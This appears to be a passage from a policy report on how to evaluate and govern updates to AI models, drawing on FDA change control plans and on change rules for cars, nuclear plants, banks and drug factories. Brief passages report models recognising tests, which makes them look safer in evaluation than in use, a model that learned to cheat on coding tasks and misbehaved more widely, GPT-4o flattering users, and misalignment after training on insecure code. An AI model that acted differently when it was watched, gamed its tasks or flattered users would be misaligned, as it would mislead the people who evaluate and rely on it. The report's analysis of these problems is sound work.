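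The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on repeated tries across a whole family of prompts, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. All five could solve every family at least once when allowed several attempts, so they had the necessary ability but did not always use it.

An average score can also make a correction look more successful than it is. If ChatGPT gives the right answer about Holmen on 97% of tries, users will still sometimes see the false story, and a court may impose a fine for each repetition. Similarly, a model that refuses a request 97% of the time, independently on each try, has a 26% chance of complying at least once in ten tries. The developer should therefore record how many cases each version passes on every try, across several wordings, as well as its average score.

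### What the comparison can miss

A comparison covers only the behaviour that its prompts bring out, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The results also depend on the format of the test. Kaplan cites an experiment from 2025 in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and began to misbehave more widely. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

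Models can also recognise tests. In Kaplan's study, two judge models gave his questions an average rating of six out of seven for how likely they were to come from a test. He also cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If both versions recognise tests equally well and react in the same way, comparing them can still detect some changes. But an update might make a model better at recognising tests, for instance because newer training text describes more of them. The new version would then appear safer in testing than the old one, even if it were no safer in use.

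Some abilities appear only after experts have worked to bring them out. A model that fails a question about a weapon when asked directly may help with it after specialists have spent days refining their prompts, adding tools or fine-tuning it. Automated prompts mostly measure what a version does readily. Replaying old attacks has a similar limit. Ford and colleagues used 726 prompts on two generations of models, and the results showed how each responded to those attacks, but not what the specialists might have achieved by studying the newer models for weaknesses.

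### Which expensive results can carry over

Developers can repeat automated tests for every change to the weights, but trials with human participants and long attacks by experts are too expensive to repeat each time. The developer therefore has to decide which results from those trials and attacks still apply to the new version. The EU Code of Practice does not specify which ones do.

A developer that has only added a filter can keep the result of a trial of whether the model helps novices make a known biological weapon. After fine-tuning, it needs evidence that the relevant ability has barely changed. It could ask both versions the same 1,500 biology and chemistry questions. If 12 answers become right and 15 become wrong, the score falls by 0.2 percentage points, and the developer can be 95% confident that the true gain is no more than about 0.4 points. Kaplan reports his own null results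 as similar bounds on the size of any undetected change. These bounds matter because a test that is too small can miss a real difference. If no answers change on 50 questions, as many as 6% of answers to similar questions could still differ.

Such a bound supports applying the human trial's result to the updated model if two conditions hold. First, scores on the questions must predict trial results well, which the developer can check if it has run both on several earlier versions. Second, novices using the old version must have fallen well short of success in the trial, so that a gain of 0.4 points on a written test is unlikely to matter. If they nearly succeeded, the developer should repeat the trial.

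Results about behaviour are harder to carry over to an updated model, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals while leaving knowledge almost unchanged. Tests of single refusals are easy to repeat, but expert attacks on a model's safeguards and long tests of agents are harder. For these, the developer could rerun a random sample of the old tests, give experts a short period to try new attacks on the updated version, and repeat the full evaluation if either result exceeds a limit set in advance. The developer still has to test the new version, because Bakman and colleagues proved that tests before an update can't guarantee how the model will behave after it.

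When a developer carries a result over to a new version, it should record which version evaluators tested and compare every later version with that one, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed. A model retrained from scratch needs new expensive evaluations even if its benchmark scores match the old ones, because there is less reason to expect that a retrained model with the same scores on written questions will also get the same results in an expert trial.

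## Changes approved in advance for medical devices

Medical device regulators already deal with software that manufacturers keep changing. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device, and needs new authorisation for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works well for a hip implant, whose design rarely changes. But manufacturers improve machine-learning software by retraining it on data from more patients, and each improvement could require a new application.

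According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA's solution began as a 2019 proposal. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the tests each one must pass, in its first application. The FDA reviews this predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022.

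The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It updates the December 2024 guidance of the same name. The agency removed the earlier version's references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group (2025) in *RA/QA News Roll*. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have a legal duty to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

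### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

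- **Data management** covers how the manufacturer will collect new cases and establish the right answer for each. The method for establishing the right answer is called the reference standard. For a cancer detector, it might be a biopsy. Developers must not have access to the test cases while they work on the model.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the software may change and what triggers a retraining, such as a set amount of new data.
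- **Performance evaluation** covers the tests, the statistical methods and the pass limits. The manufacturer compares the updated device with both the original and the latest version, and also checks functions that the update wasn't meant to change.
- **Update procedures** cover how the new version reaches users, how the manufacturer will monitor it, and when it would restore an earlier version.

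In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. For example, a manufacturer that plans to retrain a skin-lesion detector and make it work with new phone cameras has to consider the two changes together as well as separately.

### What a plan cannot do

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The indications for use specify the condition and the patients a device is for, and the FDA also considers most changes to them too hard to judge in advance. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for a model to learn autonomously or be replaced without restriction.

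If an updated device does not meet a pass limit, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

Even a listed change can need a new application. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The FDA can no longer rely on the test it approved, so the manufacturer must apply again.

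Manufacturers should state on the label that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should not describe planned changes before the manufacturer makes them, because that could mislead users. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can decline an update.

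### An alarm in intensive care

Another FDA example is software that monitors signals such as blood pressure in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model detects 90% of emergencies and the margin for lost sensitivity is three percentage points. After retraining, false alarms fall significantly and measured sensitivity is 89%. If the manufacturer has tested enough patients to be 95% confident that the true loss is below 2.5 points, it can release the update without a new application. With fewer patients, it might be 95% confident only that the loss is below four points, and the same measured result would fail.

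In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model is no worse at its old task and can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but its plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application. Retraining can therefore take a device outside its plan by giving it a useful but unexpected ability.

### How many devices have plans

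Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA between 2023 and 2025 had such a plan. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, all four elements the researchers looked for were publicly reported for 72% of the plans: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Among plans with a notification method, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, and only 30% included contacting users directly.

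*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with change control plans up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's public database and the device's own summary did not match, so counting the plans required some manual checking.

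These studies describe what the plans contain, not how the updated devices performed. One published example of an updated device is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 together with a plan. The second version adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

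Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or from 34 to 37 of the 83 patients with the disease. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and these figures imply that the new version was right about eight of them and the old one about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. The paper's McNemar test gives a p-value of 1.00, apparently because it compares how many patients each version diagnosed with the disease, which was 63 for both.

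The plan required evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than ten percentage points. That margin is wide for a device with a sensitivity of 41%, because a ten-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the cases the old version caught. The new version did much better, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity running from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. However, the study reused the 300 patients whose data had supported the first version's authorisation, and the manufacturer's own researchers took part. The study is evidence that a company can update a device under a plan, but not that the new version works as well in ordinary hospitals.

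### Narrow plans and weak monitoring

The most obvious criticism of these plans is that they cover only changes the manufacturer foresaw before the device was in use. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes narrows them further. Dabek and colleagues call the plans' low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect unidentified barriers.

Defenders could reply that the FDA has to know what a change is before it can approve it in advance. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated applications would delay improvements for patients. The recent rise in uptake in radiology suggests that uptake was low partly because the final guidance came out only in December 2024. Narrowness should matter less for factual corrections, because a developer can describe the correction procedure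 in advance without knowing which facts will turn out to be wrong.

The criticism of monitoring after release is harder to answer. The radiology review found no continuous performance monitoring and no preset triggers for retraining in the public summaries. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the rules set no numerical thresholds for an update or a rollback. They add that the FDA's adverse event database misses gradual declines in accuracy, because a slight decline does not produce a reportable event.

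The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor updated devices, and the public summaries may leave out confidential details. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) argues for concentrating extra surveillance on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and relying on ordinary safety processes for the rest. This would save effort, but a general chatbot that gives medical advice would probably be among the products needing the most surveillance.

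Afdideh and colleagues also built a monitoring system to show what the missing thresholds might look like. In a test on a sepsis prediction model, a retrained version had a sensitivity of 70.2%, down from the reference value of 72.3%. This was still above the fixed minimum of 66%, but the system sent the update for clinical review because the loss exceeded a separate tolerance of 1.5 points. The system also detected every shift to patients from a different hospital in batches of 500 or more patients, with no false alarms.

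That detector picks up changes in the patients but not in the right answers. If the authorities halve a drug's maximum dose, doctors will keep asking the same questions, so the detector will find nothing unusual. To catch outdated facts, a developer has to monitor the sources of those facts as well as its users.

### Generative AI devices

None of the six worked examples in the FDA's guidance involves a device that writes text. The agency has been considering such devices separately. In November 2025 its outside advisers discussed generative AI devices for mental health. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general and asked for views on assessing their risk, testing them before release and monitoring them afterwards.

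The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed approach in which the FDA would judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supports the idea but wants it refined. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the wider proposals drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. The paper creates no new duties.

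Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) describes a proposal for devices built on another company's language model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information in a "foundation model device master file". The FDA already has a similar arrangement for drugs, which lets it see how a supplier makes a capsule without the drug company learning the supplier's secrets.

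Such a file would help the FDA understand the model, but the device could still change whenever the developer updated the model. The device maker could prevent this by using a pinned version, a dated version that stays available after newer ones appear. The maker would then miss the developer's factual corrections and would have to supply current facts another way, such as through retrieval.

### A plan for monthly factual corrections

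The FDA's method relies on a device having one intended use, a reference standard and measurable errors. The intensive-care alarm meets these conditions. It detects instability, doctors can establish whether a patient was unstable, and the manufacturer can count missed emergencies and false alarms. A chatbot has none of these for most of its uses, because people ask it for things as varied as poems, legal advice and help with a divorce, and there is often no agreed right answer.

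Correcting facts is one of the few chatbot tasks that resemble a device's. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune its chatbot every month to correct up to 400 facts. A plan on the FDA's model might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Draft entry | Can the developer fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Description: the change | Fine-tune on up to 400 corrected facts a month; staff approve each release; no new tools or features | Yes |
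| Description: intended use | "Answers questions and helps with tasks" | No, because this excludes almost nothing |
| Protocol: data management | Two staff members check each fact against a named source; a separate team keeps the test questions | Yes for doses and dates of birth; no for disputed claims; only "I don't know" for people with no public record |
| Protocol: retraining | Fixed training method, with refusal examples mixed in; a complaint or a revised source triggers a correction | Yes |
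| Protocol: tests of corrected facts | Right on every one of five tries, in several wordings, for at least 95% of the facts | Yes |
| Protocol: tests of other behaviour | 95% confidence that refusals, honesty and respect for permissions have each fallen by less than one point since the last full evaluation | Only for the situations the test prompts cover |
| Protocol: update procedures | Publish a version number and a list of changes; restore the previous version if serious failures exceed a set rate | Mostly, but some failures will go unreported |
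| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each monthly update, and of twelve together | Only for known risks |

The developer can specify the correction almost completely. Most of the gaps concern the rest of the model's behaviour, which is what a safety evaluation is meant to check. A manufacturer can draw test cases from the patients its device is meant for, but a chatbot developer has no comparable list of everything people might ask, so its tests could miss a problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

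Monthly updates also make a test set less reliable if the developer adjusts its training after each result, because the model gradually becomes better suited to those particular questions. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. The chatbot developer could replace some of the questions every month and run the last fully evaluated version on the new ones to keep the comparison fair.

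Under the FDA's rule on failed updates, a manufacturer that doesn't release a failed improvement still has a device the FDA considers safe and effective. But if a chatbot developer withholds a failed correction, the chatbot keeps making the false statement, perhaps in breach of a court order. The plan therefore needs a fallback, such as a temporary output filter, which the developer should test in advance because it may be needed at short notice.

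No regulator currently authorises such plans for general chatbots. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act allows planned changes for high-risk systems, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that it doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A chatbot developer could still adopt a plan voluntarily. In California, a large developer that included one in its published safety framework would have to follow it, but nobody would have checked beforehand whether the pass limits were strict enough.

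## Change control in cars, nuclear plants, banks and drug manufacturing

When the FDA approves a medical device, it can also approve a list of future changes to it. Carmakers, nuclear plant operators, banks and drug manufacturers mostly decide about each change when it comes up. Regulations determine when a company may decide alone, who must check its reasoning and what it must write down. These regulations don't govern general chatbots, but a developer that fine-tunes a chatbot to correct 400 facts could borrow something from each industry.

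### Cars: an identifier for approved software

In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs type approval before it sells a new kind of car. An approval authority checks the design against separate regulations for steering, brakes and other systems. But the manufacturer can later update the software, so the car may no longer behave as it did when the authority approved it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets rules for such updates and took effect on January 22, 2021.

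Under these rules, a manufacturer can't get type approval unless it has passed an audit of how it manages updates. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software vendor itemis, the manufacturer always needs up-to-date proof of what software each vehicle type runs and whether an update affects that type's approval.

The regulation links each approval to its software through an identifier called an RXSWIN. The testing company UL gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. Its identifier begins with "RX79", followed by a number for one version of the steering software. The identifier changes when new software requires an extended or new approval, so an inspector can check whether a car is running the approved software.

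For every update, the manufacturer has to assess whether it affects an approved system, adds a function the car did not have at approval, or affects anything else the car needs to drive safely. It records the answers even if it concludes that the authority doesn't need to be involved. If the update does affect an approval, the manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that national registration laws also had to allow such updates in cars already on the road. If they didn't, an approved correction could still fail to reach existing owners.

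Suppose the 400 facts are in a car's voice assistant, which answers questions about restaurants and history but controls nothing. The manufacturer would record that the fine-tune affects no approved system and then release it. If the same model also interpreted road signs for an approved driver-assistance system, the manufacturer could hardly conclude that the approval still held without evidence that the fine-tune had not affected that task.

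A chatbot developer could use similar identifiers, one for each part of its safety evaluation, such as weapons knowledge, refusals and honesty. Adding an output filter would leave the weapons knowledge identifier unchanged, so customers could see that the old result still applied. This works less well for fine-tuning, because a chatbot's refusals and its knowledge of birth years come from the same weights. A carmaker can update the radio without changing the steering identifier because the two usually run separate programs. After a fine-tune, the chatbot developer would have to assign new identifiers to every part or run tests to justify keeping each old one.

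GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a document on a later series of amendments. Under the approach that document favours, a manufacturer updating cars that are already registered would need an identifier for every approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for the system concerned. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to list every result the developer considered, including those it decided to keep.

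### Nuclear plants: eight written criteria

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the evidence that its safety systems would handle them. 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) sets out when the operator may depart from that description without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend its licence.

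NRC guidance takes the decision in stages. The operator establishes whether the rule applies, then screens the proposal. A "change" under the rule must affect a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting an office would drop out here. If the proposal remains, the operator evaluates it against eight criteria and needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

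- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident already in the report occurs
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make possible an accident of a different type from those in the report
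- make possible a malfunction with a different result from those in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the method the report used to establish that the plant is safe

The "minimal increase" wording dates from a rule in the Federal Register (1999). Operators had been applying the earlier criteria inconsistently. The current rule still doesn't define "minimal" with a number, so people can disagree about which increases qualify.

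A developer that adopted these criteria could not screen out a fine-tune on 400 facts. It would have to evaluate the update, because its safety report would list refusals among the safeguards, and experiments such as those by Qi and colleagues show that harmless training data can weaken refusals. Suppose the old version complied with 40 of 2,000 harmful requests and the new one with 46, because the new version complied with 20 that the old one had refused and refused 14 that the old one had complied with. The compliance rate would have risen from 2.0% to 2.3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9, which is nearly half the original rate. The developer would have to explain in writing why it considers the increase minimal, or run more tests.

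The criterion on methods has no close equivalent in the AI rules. An operator can switch to a new method of calculating safety on its own only if the NRC has approved the method for that use. It can adjust its existing method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same. NRC staff explained in 1997 that comparing results from two different methods can't establish what a change to the plant did, so the operator must use the same method to analyse the plant before and after the change. Applied to chatbots, the same rule would stop a developer from replacing its refusal test in the same month as it fine-tunes the model and then reporting that the score hasn't dropped.

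Read literally, however, the rule could let a series of minimal increases add up to a large one, because operators compare each change with a report that already includes the effects of their earlier changes. The EU Code of Practice handles this better by having developers compare each update with the last fully assessed version.

The operator must keep a written evaluation of why it did not seek an amendment. It must keep records of changes to the plant for as long as the licence lasts, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a brief description of the changes it made under the rule, with a summary of each evaluation.

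#### Proposed changes to the rule

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give operators more freedom by letting them use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase in risk is minimal. This method estimates how often chains of failures would lead to a serious accident, such as damage to the reactor core. Operators would still have to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection.

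The proposal would also let operators change their methods of analysis without getting permission for each change, if they had an acceptable programme for checking them. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes this as a shift from reviewing each model to reviewing the process that establishes its credibility. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 26, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, an NRC guide that took effect in June 2026 already lets operators use an industry method based on risk as an alternative to the eight criteria.

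### Banks: reviewers who can stop a release

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, called SR 11-7, on managing the risk of errors in these models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on April 17, 2026, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

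The central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. They need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Under the guidance, the rigour of their review matters more than which part of the company they work in.

Their review, called validation, has three parts. Reviewers examine whether the model's design makes sense. They compare its outputs with what happened, for instance by checking the predicted number of defaults against how many borrowers defaulted. And they monitor whether the model keeps performing as expected when customers or markets change. How often and how thoroughly they do this depends partly on how much and how frequently the model changes, how much the bank relies on it, and what the bank uses it for.

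A fine-tune that corrects 400 facts would therefore need some revalidation, but the guidance doesn't settle how much. The change is tiny if "scope" means the facts the developer meant to correct, but it could be very large if "scope" means the behaviour that the altered weights produce. A leading chatbot also has far more users than any one bank's credit model has borrowers, which is a reason for a more thorough review. The reviewers could not be the people who prepared the fine-tune, and they would need the authority to delay it. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o, and effective challenge would have required someone able to act on those doubts.

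Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the guidance also lets a bank with an urgent need start earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Similarly, a chatbot developer facing a deadline to correct a false statement might release its fine-tuned model to a small share of users while the reviewers finish. This is riskier for a chatbot than for a bank, because a bank can cap the value of the loans that an untested model approves, but a developer can't cap the harm from one dangerous answer in the same way.

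This guidance would not apply to the chatbot, even if a bank ran it, because the regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents. The guidance is also not binding. A bank faces no supervisory criticism merely for not following it, but regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

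### Drug factories: fixed models and monitored reviewers

European drug manufacturers follow rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025 the European Commission and an international body of inspectors published a draft annex to these rules, Annex 22, which covers AI. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The annex was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, though the European Medicines Agency expected a final text by the end of the year.

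The draft is the strictest of the four regimes about which models a company may use. In critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it allows only models that are static (they don't change during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). It excludes generative AI and language models by name. A chatbot with fixed weights would meet the first condition but not normally the second, because its word choice is partly random. The exclusion may change, since GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing it and held a workshop on it in the summer of 2026.

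Suppose a factory uses a language model for a less critical task, such as drafting training material, and the model's supplier retrains it to correct 400 facts. Under the draft, the factory could use the retrained model only after treating it as a controlled change, which means assessing its impact and doing any retesting found necessary, as the software company Scilife explains. Qualified staff would also have to check that the model's outputs suited their purpose.

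An expert in the manufacturing process sets the pass criteria before testing. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory must first measure how well its staff do the job. A new version of the model could meet this standard but be less accurate than the previous one. If staff classify 95% of cases correctly and the old model classified 97% correctly, a new version that scores 96% would still pass. A developer would need a second limit, based on the previous version, to detect the drop.

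When a model assists a person's decision, the draft lets a company test the model less if the person takes responsibility for checking its output. The company must then monitor how consistently that person performs and keep records of the reviews. Some uses could require a review of every output.

Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes a case where such a review failed. A drug company used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing incidents, and its quality team approved each classification. Bhandari and the company didn't notice that one site's incidents were always rated medium or low until they compared several months of results. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave incidents a lower risk when it didn't find words like "sterile", so it rated some high-risk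 incidents as medium or low. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

Reviewers of a corrected chatbot could make the same mistake. Each of the 400 new answers might look right and each refusal reasonable, even though the model had begun to refuse one group of users more often than another. Reviewers would find this only by comparing many answers by topic and type of user.

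### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

| | Who decides | Main evidence | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | The manufacturer; the approval authority if the update affects an approval | An assessment of which approved systems the update affects | Software versions, identifiers and the assessment |
| Nuclear plants | The operator; the NRC if the change meets any of the eight criteria | A written evaluation against the criteria | The evaluation, with a summary to the NRC at least every 24 months |
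| Banks | The bank, after challenge by objective experts | Review of the design, and comparison of outputs with real outcomes | An inventory of models and documentation of their risks |
| Drug factories (draft) | The manufacturer, using criteria that a process expert approved | Tests against criteria set beforehand, plus human review | The change, the test results and the reviews |

In all four industries, the company first decides whether anyone else needs to be involved in a change, so AI developers are not unusual in judging their own updates. The regimes differ more in what happens when the company decides that nobody does. The nuclear rule is the most demanding in that case, because the operator must send the regulator a summary of the changes it made alone. A regulator that disagrees with the operator's reasoning about one change can then examine the others more closely.

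California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their criteria for a substantial modification, but not to list the updates that didn't meet them. A developer could voluntarily send such a list to a regulator or auditor twice a year, with a paragraph on each update. For the fine-tune, the paragraph would state which version it was compared with, the refusal results and why the developer didn't repeat the full evaluation. This would take little work, and it would give the auditors whom Illinois will require from 2028 something specific to check.

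Two years between reports is reasonable for a plant that may run for decades. A chatbot version may last only a few months, so its developer would have to report much more often for anyone to object while the version was still in use.

### Whether anyone can trace what a change affects

The main objection to borrowing these rules is that they assume engineers can trace which functions a change affects. A carmaker can inspect the connections between the radio and the steering, and a nuclear operator can use the plant's drawings to find the pumps that depend on a replacement valve. Nobody can trace the effects of fine-tuning on 400 facts through a model's weights in this way. A developer that fills in the same forms might state confidently that other functions are unaffected, with little evidence.

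The objection is strongest against the car rules and the screening stage of the nuclear rule, which both depend on knowing what a change affects before testing it. It is weaker against the bank guidance. The Federal Reserve accepts that examining a model's theoretical construction may be less practical for some models than measuring how interpretable they are or comparing them with other models. When a design relies heavily on expert judgment, comparing its outputs with real outcomes helps test that judgment. The NRC observes that other industries are moving from reviewing models one by one towards checking how an organisation establishes that its models are credible, and cites FDA guidance and a standard that the aviation industry is developing.

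Testing outcomes can therefore do part of the work of tracing causes. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day for dangerous help. The model wrongly complies with 1% of them, and a separate output filter misses 5% of the resulting answers. If the two safeguards fail independently, the expected number of dangerous answers that reach users is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5 \text{ a day}$$

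If tests after the fine-tune show that the model complies with 1.5%, the number rises to 7.5 a day. The developer can calculate this without knowing which weights caused the change, and can then judge that an increase of half is clearly not minimal.

The calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently, which is doubtful. An unusually worded request may get past the refusals and produce an answer the filter fails to recognise. In that case the true number is higher than five to begin with, and the developer has to test the two safeguards together.

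Outcome testing also requires knowing what happened after the model was used. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but an AI developer rarely learns what a user did with a dangerous answer. So the developer has to rely on test prompts, which cover only the situations somebody thought of.

Paired tests can measure whether an update has made a known failure more frequent. They are much worse at showing that it has not made a different type of accident possible, which the nuclear criteria also cover. Before Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, a developer comparing two versions of a model would have had little reason to include questions about whether AI should enslave humanity. Developers who can only test a model have to keep looking for new kinds of failure after release, because they cannot rule them out by tracing the effects of a change, as an engineer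 may be able to.

The developer can avoid some of this by making the correction traceable. If the 400 facts are in a document collection that the model reads only when someone asks about the people concerned, the developer can log every answer that used a changed entry. It can then show that the model responded to a request for malware without using a changed entry, much as a carmaker can show that a radio update did not affect the steering.

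## Evaluating a model that keeps learning

A developer that retrains its model every few months has time to test each version before releasing it. Under continual learning, training continues while people use the model, so its weights keep changing. The developer could train in each correction as it arrives, but the version tested in a safety evaluation might no longer be in use by the time the evaluation finished.

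Developers also want continual learning because full retraining is expensive and they can't always keep the old data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines in Bosch factories need maintenance. Factories like these produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. On data covering 25 product configurations over five years, continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

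### How a model can learn without forgetting

A model that trains only on new material tends to get worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, replay, is to mix old examples into the new training data. The developer then minimises a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ measures errors on the new material, $L_{\text{old}}$ measures how much the model has changed on the old material, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to limit that change.

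Language models can generate the old examples themselves. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a tiny model four tasks in sequence, including adding numbers and reversing digits. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed under ordinary training, but it forgot nothing when it also trained on examples it had generated before each new task. They then trained a Llama model with about a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, and almost eliminated its loss of general knowledge by penalising changes in its predictions on text it had generated. But even with replay, a small model that had already learned nearly as much as it could hold had to lose old knowledge to gain new.

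Another remedy is to penalise changes to important weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called their version elastic weight consolidation. After the model has learned task A, the developer estimates how much each weight matters to that task, then trains the model on task B with this loss:

$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

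$L_B$ is the loss on task B, $w_1$ is the current value of the first weight, and $a_1$ is its value after task A. The importance $F_1$ estimates how sharply errors on task A rise when that weight moves. Every other weight has a term of the same form. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. If $\lambda = 1$ and two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1, moving the first by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss and moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0125, so training mostly changes the second.

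Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, it never learned to play more than one, but with the penalty it learned several. The method is harder to apply to large language models because the developer needs reliable importance estimates for billions of weights. *MSSR* (2026) describes replay as more practical for that reason.

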